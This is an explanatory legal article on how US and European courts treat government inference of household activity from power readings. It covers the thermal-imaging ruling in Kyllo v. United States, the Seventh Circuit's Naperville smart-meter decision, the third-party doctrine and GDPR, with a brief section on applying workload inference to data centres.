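# Court rulings on smart meter data and the legality of inferring activity from power use

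## What power readings reveal and the legal questions they raise

Lights, ovens, pumps and computers draw power when they run, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat, so anyone who can measure a building's power use or heat can guess what is happening inside. Police have done this for decades, mostly to find indoor cannabis farms, whose lamps use a lot of electricity. Over the past quarter century, courts in the United States, Canada and Europe have ruled on when a government may collect these measurements and infer activity from them, and their rulings depend a good deal on the instrument used.

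### Meters, cameras and reading intervals

A traditional electricity meter keeps a running total, which a utility worker reads about once a month. The utility learns how much electricity a customer used in each billing period, but not when. Even these totals can arouse suspicion. *Smart Meter Data*, a 2012 report by the US Congressional Research Service, describes how agents looking for cannabis growers compared a suspect's bills with average household use.

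A smart meter records consumption at short intervals and can send the readings to the utility without anyone visiting. These readings are called interval data, though European texts often call them a load curve. A meter that records every 15 minutes takes 96 readings a day, or 2,880 in a 30-day month.

| Reading interval | Readings per day | Readings in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | – | 1 |
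| 30 minutes | 48 | 1,440 |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 2,880 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 43,200 |
| 1 second | 86,400 | 2,592,000 |

A thermal camera, unlike a smart meter, detects the infrared radiation that virtually all objects emit and turns it into a picture of relative warmth. The device in *Kyllo v. United States*, the 2001 U.S. Supreme Court decision that made thermal imaging of a home a search, showed cool surfaces as black and hot ones as white. Such a picture shows that one stretch of roof or wall is warmer than its surroundings at the moment of the scan, but it doesn't measure electricity use or record changes over time. However, an officer can take it from a parked car without the utility's help.

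### How a reading becomes a statement about activity

A load signature is the characteristic pattern in which an appliance or machine draws power. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a case about an Illinois city's smart meters, the federal Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals noted that a refrigerator draws power differently from a television, a respirator or a grow light. An analyst with a library of such patterns can search a household's readings for matches. Engineers call this non-intrusive load monitoring because it needs only measurements taken where electricity enters the building.

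If someone boils a 3-kilowatt kettle for three minutes at 6:40 in the morning, it uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours. In one-second data, the household's demand jumps by 3,000 watts, stays there for 180 readings, then drops back. Few household appliances produce this pattern, so an analyst can infer with some confidence that a person was awake and in the kitchen at 6:40. A 15-minute reading averages the same energy over the quarter hour, so it appears as an extra 600 watts. In a half-hour reading it appears as 300 watts, the same figure that a television and a computer left on for half an hour would produce. An analyst can't infer any of this activity from the monthly total, which rises by only 0.15 kilowatt-hours.

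Finer intervals support stronger inferences because they rule out other explanations. The height, duration and exact timing of a jump in power use each exclude some appliances, and averaging over a longer interval obscures all three. Large loads that run for hours are much easier to detect in averaged data. If a household charges a car at 7 kilowatts from midnight to 4 a.m., eight consecutive half-hour readings are each 3.5 kilowatt-hours higher than they would otherwise be, which is noticeable without one-second data.

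Much of the legal writing on smart meters relies on older, rather confident claims about what an analyst can learn from the coarser intervals that utilities use. The Congressional Research Service quoted a 2010 federal standards report's claim that 15-minute data can "pinpoint the use of most major home appliances", and described an Italian study that identified heavy appliances from such data with 90% accuracy. Newer work is more cautious. In *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found the half-hour readings that Irish meters record too coarse to identify most individual appliances, because a kettle or an electric shower can start and finish inside a single interval.

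One method for estimating each appliance category's share of a home's electricity consumption combines meter data with a short questionnaire about the home. In one test household, estimates from the questionnaire alone differed from the reference figures by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The error was 18 points using meter data without the household's answers and 3.2 points using both, so the readings added very little to the questionnaire. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the test covered a single home and the reference figures were an energy supplier's own estimates, but the overall pattern is plausible. In a separate test, a rival algorithm attributed substantial consumption to an electric car and an electric water heater that did not exist.

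Half-hour data can still reveal private activity. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues could still look for car charging and immersion heating directly in the readings, and they cite earlier Irish research that classified household characteristics from the shape of consumption alone. A study of 30-minute data also does not refute a finding about heavy appliances at 15 minutes. Utility interval data seems to be good evidence of routines, absences and large loads, but poor evidence of minor activities and who did them. It also produces false positives, which matter a great deal if a police officer is drawing the inference.

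### The American questions

In the United States, the main constraint on such inferences is the Fourth Amendment. It protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and it allows warrants only on probable cause. In a case about meter data, a court must decide whether the government acted and whether that act was a search. If both are true, the court then decides whether the search was reasonable.

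The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a private company that reads its own customers' meters for billing cannot violate it, however detailed the readings. This holds even if the company is heavily regulated. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, the Supreme Court declined to treat a private utility that had cut off a customer's electricity as an arm of the state. A city-owned utility, however, is part of the government, and Franklin (2021) stresses in *The Fourth Amendment in Your Shower* that the Naperville litigation would have looked quite different had a private company supplied the town.

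The Fourth Amendment can apply to a privately owned utility if the government is directing it. When a federal programme against hijacking required airlines to search passengers, a federal appeals court held that an airline's search counted as a government search. The Congressional Research Service reasoned from that case that the amendment would probably apply if officials asked a utility to record power use at shorter intervals than usual, or if they ran all customers' data through police computers. A police request for records is a government act whoever owns the meter, so the open question in that case is whether the customer has any protected interest in the records.

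In constitutional law, a search is a government act that intrudes on property or on a reasonable expectation of privacy. The privacy part of this definition comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth. The Supreme Court held that it made no difference that the agents had not physically entered the booth. Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion, which the National Constitution Center reprints in part, supplied the test that courts still use. The person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

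Read literally, the first half of the test would let the government end people's privacy rights by announcing that it will ignore them. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of an announcement on national television that officers would henceforth enter homes at will, after which nobody would expect privacy at home. The Court said that in such a case courts should ask what people are entitled to expect. This is somewhat relevant to metering because a utility can easily tell its customers that it records everything. The test itself has survived repeated criticism. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about cell-phone location records, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued for replacing it with a test based on property alone, but the majority kept it.

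If there was a search, the court asks whether it was reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime generally requires a warrant, which must specifically describe the scope of the search and which a neutral magistrate may issue only on probable cause. Probable cause means, roughly, facts that make it fairly likely that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Searches for other purposes can be lawful without a warrant, and courts judge them by weighing the intrusion against the public interest. The Seventh Circuit used this balancing test because the city was running a power grid, not investigating anyone.

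### Records in someone else's hands

Utilities, rather than their customers, keep interval data, which makes the third-party doctrine relevant. Under this rule, a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to a business.

The rule took its modern form in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). After a fire in a Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller exposed a distillery and untaxed whiskey, federal agents subpoenaed two banks he used, and the banks handed over checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Court held that Miller had no protected interest in these documents because they were the banks' business records, which he neither owned nor possessed. He had also given the information to the banks voluntarily, and a depositor takes the risk that a bank will pass information on, even if he revealed it for a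 limited purpose. Miller pointed out that a federal statute required banks to keep these records, but the Court thought this made no difference. An argument that the doctrine doesn't cover smart meter data simply because metering is compulsory would have to overcome that part of the opinion.

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to dialled telephone numbers. A man who had robbed a woman in Baltimore began calling her, and the police, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to attach a pen register, a device that records dialled numbers, to the suspect's line. The Court held that this was not a search. It reasoned that telephone users know they convey numbers to the company and that the company can record them, so they assume the risk of disclosure. The Court gave no weight to the fact that the suspect called from his own home, or to whether the company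 would normally have kept a record of local calls. But it did give weight to the device's limits, since a pen register did not pick up the conversation or show whether anyone had answered.

A meter reading superficially fits this pattern quite well, because the customer takes electricity from a company, knows that the company measures it, and gets a bill. But interval data is a by-product of living in a house with electricity, whereas a caller deliberately sends a dialled number. Interval data also reveals much more about what happens indoors than a pen register reveals about a call. And customers have little choice about producing it, because they can hardly go without power. The Congressional Research Service raised all of these objections in 2012, when no court had yet ruled on smart meters, and the Supreme Court has since limited the doctrine for some digital records, most recently in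 *Chatrie*.

### The European questions

European courts start from two texts. The older is the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds all members of the Council of Europe, including states outside the European Union such as Switzerland. Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. A court first asks whether a public authority has interfered with that right. The threshold is fairly low, because the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg treats even storing data about someone's private life as an interference.

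Most of the argument is therefore about whether the interference is justified. It must have a basis in law that people can find and whose effects they can reasonably foresee. It must also pursue an aim on the Convention's list, which energy policy easily does because the list includes public safety, the prevention of crime and the economic well-being of the country. Finally, it must be necessary in a democratic society, which in practice means that it meets a pressing social need and goes no further than that need requires. The interval between readings matters for this last test, because if daily totals would serve the purpose, the state has to explain why it wants a reading every 15 minutes.

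The second text is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It covers both private companies and public bodies, so who owns the utility matters much less than it does in the United States. The regulation applies only to personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Readings linked to a named householder's account qualify, and they still qualify with the name removed if someone could reasonably work out whose they are. Data about a company alone is not personal data.

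Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal bases. Three come up often with meters: the customer's consent, performing a contract such as the supply agreement, and complying with a legal obligation such as a national metering law. The others are carrying out a task in the public interest, protecting someone's life, and pursuing the legitimate interests of whoever uses the data, which public authorities cannot invoke when performing their tasks. A legal basis for one use does not automatically cover another. A supplier that needs a monthly total to issue a bill cannot use billing to justify keeping a load curve. Police work on criminal cases falls under a separate EU directive.

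### From houses to data centres

A data centre, a building full of computers that run other people's software or train AI models, also draws electricity through a meter and gives off heat. Proposals to oversee large-scale computation give governments a reason to attempt workload inference, which means estimating what kind of computation a facility is running from its power use, heat or other physical measurements. Inference from power readings has already been tried on more than household appliances. *Real Time NILM Based Power Monitoring of Identical Induction Motors* (2026) describes a laboratory stand-in for a textile factory, in which sensors logged three identical motors and a lighting circuit about every five seconds for 15 days, through all 16 combinations of on and off. Studies of houses and motors cannot settle whether power readings can separate one computing job from another in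 a hall with thousands of identical processors. The legal questions carry over more directly. A court would still ask who took the readings and on whose orders, whether taking them was a search or an interference, and what justified it. But the building would not be a home, and the data would often describe a company rather than a living person.

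## Kyllo v. United States: thermal imaging of a home

Kyllo v. United States is the leading American ruling on sensing a building from outside. In 1991 William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, began to suspect that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home, part of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. At 3:20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, Elliott and a second agent pointed a thermal imager, the Agema Thermovision 210, at the building to look for heat from grow lamps. They scanned the front from Elliott's vehicle across the street and the back from the street behind. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the garage roof was hot.

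In its 2001 opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that the roof over the garage and one side wall were hot compared with the rest of Kyllo's home, and much warmer than the neighbours' homes. Elliott correctly concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under halide lamps, though the image showed no lamps or plants. The trial court found that the device emitted no rays, could not see through walls or windows, and showed no people or activity inside. A defence expert explained in a report that only the outline of the house was visible at the camera's default settings, and that turning up the gain and contrast made the walls and roof look hotter than they were.

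To get a warrant, Elliott gave a magistrate judge the thermal imaging results, tips from informants, and Kyllo's subpoenaed utility bills. The search turned up more than 100 plants. Kyllo asked the trial court to exclude the evidence, lost, and pleaded guilty on condition that he could appeal. A divided appeals court first ruled for him, then withdrew that opinion and, after the panel's membership changed, ruled against him. It reasoned that he had not tried to hide the escaping heat, and that "amorphous 'hot spots'" on a roof and wall exposed nothing intimate. Every other federal appeals court with a standing decision on the question had also approved thermal imaging without a warrant.

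### The holding

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg and Breyer. The Court held that the government conducts a search when it uses a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could not previously have learned without physically entering. Such a search is "presumptively unreasonable without a warrant".

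Scalia tied the rule to physical entry to preserve the degree of privacy that people had against the government when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. An eighteenth-century constable would have had to enter a house to learn which room was warmest, so an agent who learns the same thing with a thermal camera needs a warrant too.

Scalia rejected the government's argument that the scan was lawful because it revealed no private activities, writing that in a home "all details are intimate details". In earlier cases, the Court had found unlawful searches when police learned only that a can of ether was in a house, or read the registration number on a turntable. He also thought a rule limited to intimate details would be unworkable, because an officer can't know before a scan what it will pick up. Even the crude Agema might reveal when "the lady of the house" took her nightly sauna, while a far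 better device might detect only that someone had left a closet light on.

After ruling for Kyllo on the thermal imaging, the Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the tips and utility bills would have justified the warrant without the images.

### Heat that has already left the house

The government mainly argued that the imager had detected only heat radiating from the outside of the house. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor and Kennedy, based much of his dissent on this point. He distinguished surveillance "through the wall", which gives direct access to a private space, from surveillance "off the wall", which collects what anyone outside could in principle notice.

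Stevens pointed out that a neighbour or passer-by may feel the heat coming from a building, particularly if the occupant vents it, as Kyllo did. They may also notice that snow melts faster and rain dries faster on a warm roof. Nobody would call noticing these things a search. Stevens thought it would still not be a search if the neighbour invited an officer onto her property to check her impression with a sensitive thermometer, and he saw no reason why the answer should change when the officer measures the heat from across the street. He compared the heat to the smell from a kitchen or an opium den, which enters the public domain once it leaves the building.

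He also thought the majority had weighed the interests wrongly. In his view, officials have good reasons to monitor what comes out of buildings, including smoke, odourless gases and radioactive emissions, and should be able to do so without constitutional litigation. He considered the privacy interest trivial. People insulate their homes to keep heat in, not to hide it, and the rare homeowner who produces extraordinary amounts of heat and wants to keep this secret can add insulation.

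Scalia answered that the argument would allow far too much. A powerful directional microphone picks up only sound that has left a house, and a satellite camera picks up only light that has left it. In *Katz*, the telephone booth case, the agents' listening device picked up only sound waves that reached the outside of the booth, and the Court still found a search. The Justice Department was already advertising research projects on through-the-wall radar and handheld ultrasound, and Scalia thought the rule had to take account of these more advanced systems too.

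Scalia called the melting snow irrelevant. Police could learn how many people are in a house by watching it all year, he reasoned, but that doesn't allow them to break in and count. He added that nobody outside on the night of the scan could have perceived the relative heat of Kyllo's home without an imager.

Stevens distinguished *Katz* because the agents there had heard the words of a conversation, which he considered equivalent to being in the booth. He compared the thermal imager to a device that recorded only how loudly the caller was speaking. He would have restricted technology only where it gave its user the "functional equivalent of actual presence" in a private place. Scalia replied that if police could not have judged the volume without being in the booth, measuring it should count as a search even under Stevens's own standard.

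Stevens was surely right that this scan revealed very little. Scalia more or less admitted it, writing that one could look at the videotape and find no "significant" loss of privacy. But Stevens accepted that a sufficiently revealing device would be a problem, and he never gave police a usable way to tell which thermal imagers were permissible. The majority's rule is easier for an officer to follow, though it also forbids some fairly harmless measurements.

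### Can an inference be a search?

Elliott measured the warmth of a roof and a wall, and inferred everything else he believed about the garage. Stevens found it "quite absurd" to call an agent's thought processes a search, whether the agent correctly concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana or wrongly concluded that someone was taking a sauna. Police had long been free to infer what happened in a home from discarded rubbish, dialled telephone numbers and, as in this case, utility records. Stevens also imagined an officer with an infrared camera who watches a man carry a pizza through the side door of a house at night and concludes that someone inside likes pizza. He supposed that this officer would have violated the Constitution, because the majority's rule covered "any information regarding the interior of the home".

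Scalia thought that if the need for inference made surveillance lawful, even through-the-wall radar would be lawful, because someone has to analyse its output. He also relied on *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which police had inferred from the signal of a beeper hidden in a can of ether that the can was inside a house. The Court had held that this was a search. Stevens objected that the unlawful act in *Karo* was monitoring the beeper, not drawing inferences from its signal afterwards.

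In a footnote, Scalia wrote that if the dissent meant "only that an inference is not a search, we certainly agree". But he maintained that measuring the heat coming from the house was a search.

The two sides disagreed less about inference than their language suggests. All nine justices accepted that reasoning from information is not in itself a search, and they divided over whether agents may take this kind of measurement. Under Scalia's reasoning, a government cannot defend an otherwise unlawful measurement by pointing out that somebody had to interpret it. The Seventh Circuit relied on this when it held that a city's collection of 15-minute meter readings was a search. But *Kyllo* is of little help to someone who objects only to the analysis of readings that the government obtained lawfully. That person needs to show that the collection was a search, or find some other legal limit on how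 officials may use the data.

### What happens when everyone owns a thermal camera

The most vulnerable part of the holding is the phrase "not in general public use". If thermal cameras become ordinary household tools, police could argue that scanning a home is no longer a search. Stevens called this criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy seems likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get.

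Stevens doubted that the Agema imager was uncommon enough, even in 2001, to fall outside general public use. According to evidence in the case, the manufacturer had made close to a thousand units of that model and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and a competing product numbered 5,000 to 6,000 units. Anyone could rent an imager by telephone from half a dozen national companies. Stevens suggested a hearing on whether this amounted to general public use. Scalia declined, saying that the Court could "quite confidently" conclude that thermal imaging was not routine. He attributed the criterion to precedent, especially *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), in which the Court had let police look into a fenced garden from an aeroplane because private and commercial flights overhead were routine.

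Thermal imagers soon became less expensive. According to *Peeping Techno-Toms* (2002), a law review article about the ruling, a cheap imager cost more than $12,000, and the high-end models used from helicopters cost over $100,000. By 2010, handheld thermal cameras started at about $2,000, and an infrared thermometer, which measures one spot at a time, cost as little as $50. The law professor Orin Kerr gave these figures in *Can the Police Now Use Thermal Imaging Devices Without a Warrant* (2010), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He had tried a $120 infrared thermometer on his own house in winter. By moving it across the outside walls, he could roughly locate the radiators, because the wall next to them was 5 to 10 degrees warmer. KNKX (2014), a public radio station, later reported on the first thermal imager designed for smartphones and also raised the question of whether police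 could now use thermal imaging without a warrant under *Kyllo*.

Kerr wasn't sure of the answer, but he thought there was a decent case that police could already use at least the simple thermometers without a warrant. The question is hard partly because the Court never defined the "device". If all infrared sensors count as one device, the $50 thermometers may mean that the cameras are in general public use too. If a court treats cameras separately, the warrant requirement could last longer for them, although Kerr's experiment suggests that a patient officer could get much the same information from either.

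In its 2018 smart meter ruling, the Seventh Circuit complained that the Supreme Court had offered little guidance on when a technology is in general public use. It read *Kyllo* to require a technology that is "both widely available and routinely used by the general public". Smart meters did not meet this standard because only part of a specialised industry had adopted them. On the same reading, sales figures alone would not settle whether thermal cameras qualify. One could argue that the relevant use is pointing a camera at other people's homes, which few owners do routinely, whereas the flights in *Ciraolo* did pass over people's gardens. That argument seems reasonable, but *Kyllo* does not clearly require it.

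The Seventh Circuit has since found that video cameras are in general public use. Investigators had mounted three on utility poles and filmed the outside of a suspected drug dealer's home for nearly 18 months without a warrant. Writing for the court in *United States v. Travis Tuggle*, Judge Flaum (2021) held that this was not a search, partly because cameras are now so common. He was uneasy about the result and warned of a "perilous circularity" in which people expect less privacy from a technology as they adopt it, which gives the government more freedom to use it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Khabbaz (2022), in *Unmanned Stakeouts*, criticised the Court for missing a chance to update a doctrine that lower courts apply inconsistently. FindLaw reported that the Seventh Circuit reaffirmed the ruling in 2024, when another defendant asked it to reconsider.

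*Tuggle* is only weak evidence of how courts would rule on thermal imaging. The pole cameras recorded what any passer-by could see, so the police would probably have won even if cameras had been rare. A hard case would involve a cheap, popular device that reveals details of a home's interior nobody outside could otherwise learn.

State constitutions can avoid the problem. In the Alaska Supreme Court case *State of Alaska v. Mckelvey* (2024), troopers flew past a rural home at about 600 feet and photographed its greenhouse with a lens that magnified the view roughly nine times. According to the digital rights group EFF, the state argued in part that the camera and lens were commercially available. The court observed that federal judges treat general public use as a question of fact about what people commonly do. Under Alaska's constitution, judges instead ask whether leaving a form of surveillance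 unregulated would reduce privacy to a degree "inconsistent with the aims of a free and open society". The court required a warrant. The ruling is binding only in Alaska, but this kind of protection doesn't automatically weaken as cameras get cheaper.

*Kyllo* itself may also leave room to protect homes from technology that is in general public use. Earlier in his opinion, Scalia wrote that obtaining details of a home's interior with sense-enhancing technology is a search "at least where (as here)" the technology is not in general public use. In his reply to Stevens, he said that public use "may be a factor" and that the Court was declining to re-examine it in this case. Neither remark commits the Court to withdrawing protection once a device becomes popular. However, the final statement of the holding is less tentative, and the Seventh Circuit quoted that version in both of its cases.

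### The 2026 reaffirmation and the limits of the rule

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Kyllo* again in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. The government had argued that obtaining two hours of a suspect's cell-phone location records was too limited to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not depend on "the quality or quantity of information" that officials obtain. She noted that thermal imaging had counted as a search even though it was unlikely to detect anything intimate.

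The quotation has a wider scope in *Chatrie* than it had in 2001. Scalia wrote that the protection "of the home" had never depended on the quality or quantity of information, just after contrasting homes with an industrial complex. Kagan applied the principle to records of a person's movements, in public as well as in private. She did not revisit how common a device must become before police can use it freely. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, cited *Kyllo* among cases in which the Court had weighed a technology's prevalence, cost, precision and intrusiveness, so the question of public use remains.

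*Kyllo*'s holding covers only homes. Scalia repeatedly tied the rule to the interior of the home, and he wrote that an industrial complex does not share the home's "sanctity". Stevens thought the rule was too narrow as well as too broad. He argued that if a device gave its user the equivalent of access to an office building, the same protection should apply there, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The majority did not adopt his suggestion.

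The holding also concerns sensing that government agents do themselves, not a neighbour's use of a thermal camera attached to a phone. The agents in Oregon had Kyllo's electricity records as well as the thermal scan, but the Court did not decide whether they needed a warrant for the utility bills.

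## Naperville: collecting 15-minute meter data is a search

In August 2018, three judges of the Seventh Circuit unanimously held that the city of Naperville, a Chicago suburb of about 148,000 people, searches its residents' homes when it collects their smart meter readings every 15 minutes. They also held that the search was reasonable, so the city won. Federal agents in *Kyllo* had used a thermal imager on one suspect's home, but Naperville had a meter on every home, because it owns the local electric utility and residents have to buy their power from it. EFF, which had filed a brief urging the court to overturn the lower court's ruling, described the case as the first on whether the Fourth Amendment protects smart meter data.

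### The programme and the lawsuit

The Department of Energy awarded Naperville $11 million for modernising the electricity grid under the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the federal stimulus law of 2009. The city was one of 99 electricity providers to receive these grants, which covered up to half of a project's costs (Pedroza 2019, *What Constitutes a Reasonable Search?*). In January 2012, the city began replacing its meters with smart meters that record electricity use every 15 minutes. It keeps the readings for up to three years, or about 105,000 readings per home.

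Residents could not opt out of having a smart meter. Those who objected could ask for a "non-wireless" meter, which was a smart meter with its radio switched off. It cost $68.35 to install and another $24.75 a month, according to Judge John Lee's 2014 opinion in the trial court. A utility worker collected the readings by hand, and they were just as detailed.

A residents' group called Naperville Smart Meter Awareness tried and failed to put the programme to a public vote, and sued the city in federal court. It claimed, among other things, that the meters' radio waves were a health risk, but only its privacy claims mattered on appeal. The group alleged that the readings show when people are home, when they sleep and eat, and which appliances they own and use. It added that an electric car's charging pattern could reveal its owner's travel habits.

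Lee rejected the Fourth Amendment claim three times. In 2014 he imagined a graph of one home's power use that peaked at about 7 p.m. He wrote that any explanation of the peak would rest on "nothing more than guesses and assumptions", because total power use doesn't show which appliances are running. At most, someone might guess that a resident was home, which a passer-by could also guess from a lit window or a car in the driveway.

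The residents then added an allegation that commercial software could break down a home's total consumption by appliance. In July 2015, Lee refused to let them proceed with the claim because they had alleged only what the city could do with the data, not that it was running such software. The legal blog post *There is no REP in the information provided by a “smart meter”* (REP stands for "reasonable expectation of privacy") quotes his ruling at length. The residents appealed.

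### Why collecting the data is a search

The Seventh Circuit compared the city's meter readings with the thermal imaging in *Kyllo*. The imager showed only that something in the house was giving off a lot of heat. If the residents' allegations were true, the meter readings showed a household's daily routine, so the court considered them "at least as rich". It noted that police could also use them to infer, as the agents in *Kyllo* had, that someone was using grow lights, which produce very high readings, sometimes at odd hours. With years of readings and a library of load signatures, police could be more confident of this than with a thermal imager, and they could repeat the analysis for many homes "with little effort".

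Lee had considered what the city was doing with the readings, but the appeals court looked at what they could reveal and held that the city conducts a search when it collects them. It therefore did not matter that nobody at the utility was trying to find out when people showered. This is probably the most far-reaching part of the ruling, because it means a government utility cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by promising not to analyse the detailed readings it collects from homes, although such a promise may help to show that the search is reasonable.

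The city also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that residents had given up any expectation of privacy in the data by entering into a "voluntary relationship" with it to buy electricity. The court first answered that there was no third party, because the residents were challenging the city's own collection of the data. For the same reason, it declined to follow *McIntyre*, an earlier appeals court decision about police who had obtained traditional meter readings from a utility.

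The court added that the third-party doctrine would not help the city even if the utility counted as a third party. It said the residents had no real alternative, and "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". The judges relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court's decision two months earlier on cell-phone location records. They reasoned that people do not accept the risk of near-constant monitoring by choosing to have electricity at home.

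This second answer is rather tentative, because the judges wrote only that they "doubt" the Supreme Court's older cases on bank records and dialled numbers extend this far. They did not discuss the passage in *Miller* that treated a legal duty to keep records as irrelevant. *Naperville* is therefore of limited use to a private utility's customer who objects when police obtain interval data from the company. The company is a third party, so the customer can rely only on the court's doubts.

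### Why the search was reasonable

The judges began with *Kyllo*'s presumption against searching a home without a warrant, but found that the city overcame it because the public interest in the programme outweighed the intrusion on residents.

To assess the intrusion, the Seventh Circuit turned to *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a 1967 Supreme Court decision about an administrative search, which is an inspection or data demand made to enforce a regulation rather than to investigate a crime. A San Francisco tenant had refused to let a housing inspector into his apartment without a warrant, and the city had issued him a criminal citation. The Supreme Court accepted that a routine inspection is less hostile than a police search, but held that the city still needed a warrant under the Fourth Amendment to inspect his home.

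The occupant won in *Camara*, so the Seventh Circuit had to explain why Naperville's residents should lose. It noted that a housing inspector enters the home, which the Supreme Court had considered a serious threat to personal and family security, while a utility can read a meter from outside. An inspection can also easily lead to prosecution, because most fire, health and housing codes carry criminal penalties. The court thought this risk was minimal in Naperville, where, to its knowledge, "using too much electricity is not yet a crime". Utility employees, not police, collected and reviewed the readings. The city had also adopted a "Smart Grid Customer Bill of Rights", under which the utility would not give customer data to police without a warrant or court order.

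The court weighed this reduced privacy interest against the benefits of smart meters. Regular readings help a utility restore power faster after an outage. They also let it charge different prices at different times, which encourages customers to use less electricity when demand is highest. The utility also saves money because its workers visit homes less often. The court found these benefits substantial enough to make the search reasonable under both the Fourth Amendment and the Illinois Constitution.

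The court didn't ask whether less detailed data would have provided the same benefits. A utility that charges one price by day and another by night needs only two totals per customer each month, not 2,880 readings, and the meter can add up those totals itself. Keeping readings for three years doesn't help restore power after a storm. The city might still have won if the court had asked, because American courts don't generally require the government to choose the least intrusive method. But a European court deciding whether the collection was necessary would have taken these points seriously.

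### The limits of the ruling

The Seventh Circuit warned that its conclusion could change if a city collected readings at shorter intervals, or if police or city officials outside the utility could get the data more easily. It added that Naperville could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a genuine opportunity to consent.

The residents had alleged that their meters could also record every five minutes, so the city might be able to cross the first of these lines by changing a setting. The court did not indicate where that line is. Franklin finds it striking that the judges tied their conclusion to the 15-minute interval but, when balancing the two sides' interests, never mentioned how often the city collected data.

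*Too Smart by Half?*, a commentary on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, approves of the result but predicts that access by police and regulators will matter most in future cases. It adds that smart meter data would raise more serious Fourth Amendment problems if certain patterns of consumption became criminal or regulatory violations. Stealing electricity is already a crime, and Pedroza notes that companies market meter analytics partly as a way to detect it, and that the court did not consider a utility that uses its readings to help prosecute thieves. The remark about using too much electricity is accurate, but it leaves out theft, the offence that a utility has the strongest reason to look for.

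The ruling covers homes served by a government-owned utility. Naperville also installed smart meters at thousands of businesses, but the residents challenged only the collection of household data, and the court based its first holding on the Fourth Amendment's special protection of the home. The court did not decide whether collecting the same data from a shop or factory would be a search.

### What the court took on trust

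No court has tested the evidence about what Naperville's readings reveal. Lee had rejected the residents' new complaint as futile, so the appeals court had to assume its factual allegations were true and decide whether they stated a valid legal claim. No expert testified, and nobody examined readings from an actual Naperville home. The residents supported their allegations with academic studies and references to commercial software that could identify appliances.

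The court acknowledged in its conclusion that it was accepting the allegations as true, but it often wrote as though they were established facts. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, found this odd. He saw no evidence in the record that 15-minute readings reveal precise details of life inside a home, although the court's first holding depended on that claim. In his view, the court had treated a complaint's description of some journal articles as the truth about smart meters in every home.

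Kerr is right that this is a weakness. The allegations about meals and specific appliances might not have survived a trial, because 15-minute readings are poor evidence of minor activities. Still, a trial might not have changed the first holding. *Kyllo* protects even trivial details of a home's interior, and a three-year record of when a house was occupied is not trivial. Lee's passer-by could learn whether someone seemed to be home on one evening, but would have to watch the house for years to learn as much as the utility.

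The early stage of the case also hurt the residents. The judges found that the benefits of smart meters outweighed the residents' privacy before the residents could challenge those benefits at trial. For evidence of the benefits, the judges relied mainly on a survey of the technology and a federal web page.

The judges could have ruled for the city by assuming that the collection was a search and finding it reasonable. A court that disagrees with the holding that it was a search could therefore argue that this holding was unnecessary to the outcome. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Pedroza reports that the residents did not appeal further, so the Supreme Court did not review it.

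### Can a utility search a home by measuring its own supply?

Kerr's more basic objection was that Naperville's utility was merely recording how much electricity it sent to its own customers, while the agents in *Kyllo* had brought a new tool to a stranger's home. Under traditional Fourth Amendment law, someone who takes part in a transaction can record what happens without searching the other party. The Supreme Court established this in undercover-agent cases such as *Hoffa v. United States*. A suspect who talks to an undercover agent can't complain under the Fourth Amendment that the agent was working for the government.

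According to Kerr, the third-party doctrine applies the same principle when someone gives information to a private person or company, which then hands it to the government. He therefore thought the court had its argument "a bit backwards" when it counted the absence of a third party in the residents' favour. In his view, their case should have been harder because they had dealt with the government directly. Notice & Comment similarly argues that a service provider can surely look at information its customers share with it, and that the doctrine matters when some other part of government wants to see it.

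This is a good objection to the court's first answer, but it doesn't really defeat the second. Someone who confides in an undercover agent could have said nothing, whereas a household in Naperville cannot withhold its 15-minute readings and still have electricity. The undercover-agent cases would better fit a town where customers could keep their old meters and some chose smart meters to get cheaper electricity at night. The Seventh Circuit might well agree, given what it said about consent.

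Kerr also noted that the city's network had always carried information about how much electricity each home was using. He read the opinion to mean that the city began to search homes only when it started recording this information at short intervals. If so, the decision to keep detailed records matters legally even when the government already supplies the service that generates them.

### Did the court understate the intrusion?

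Franklin, writing in the *North Carolina Law Review*, agrees that the collection was a search but argues that the court greatly underestimated how invasive it was.

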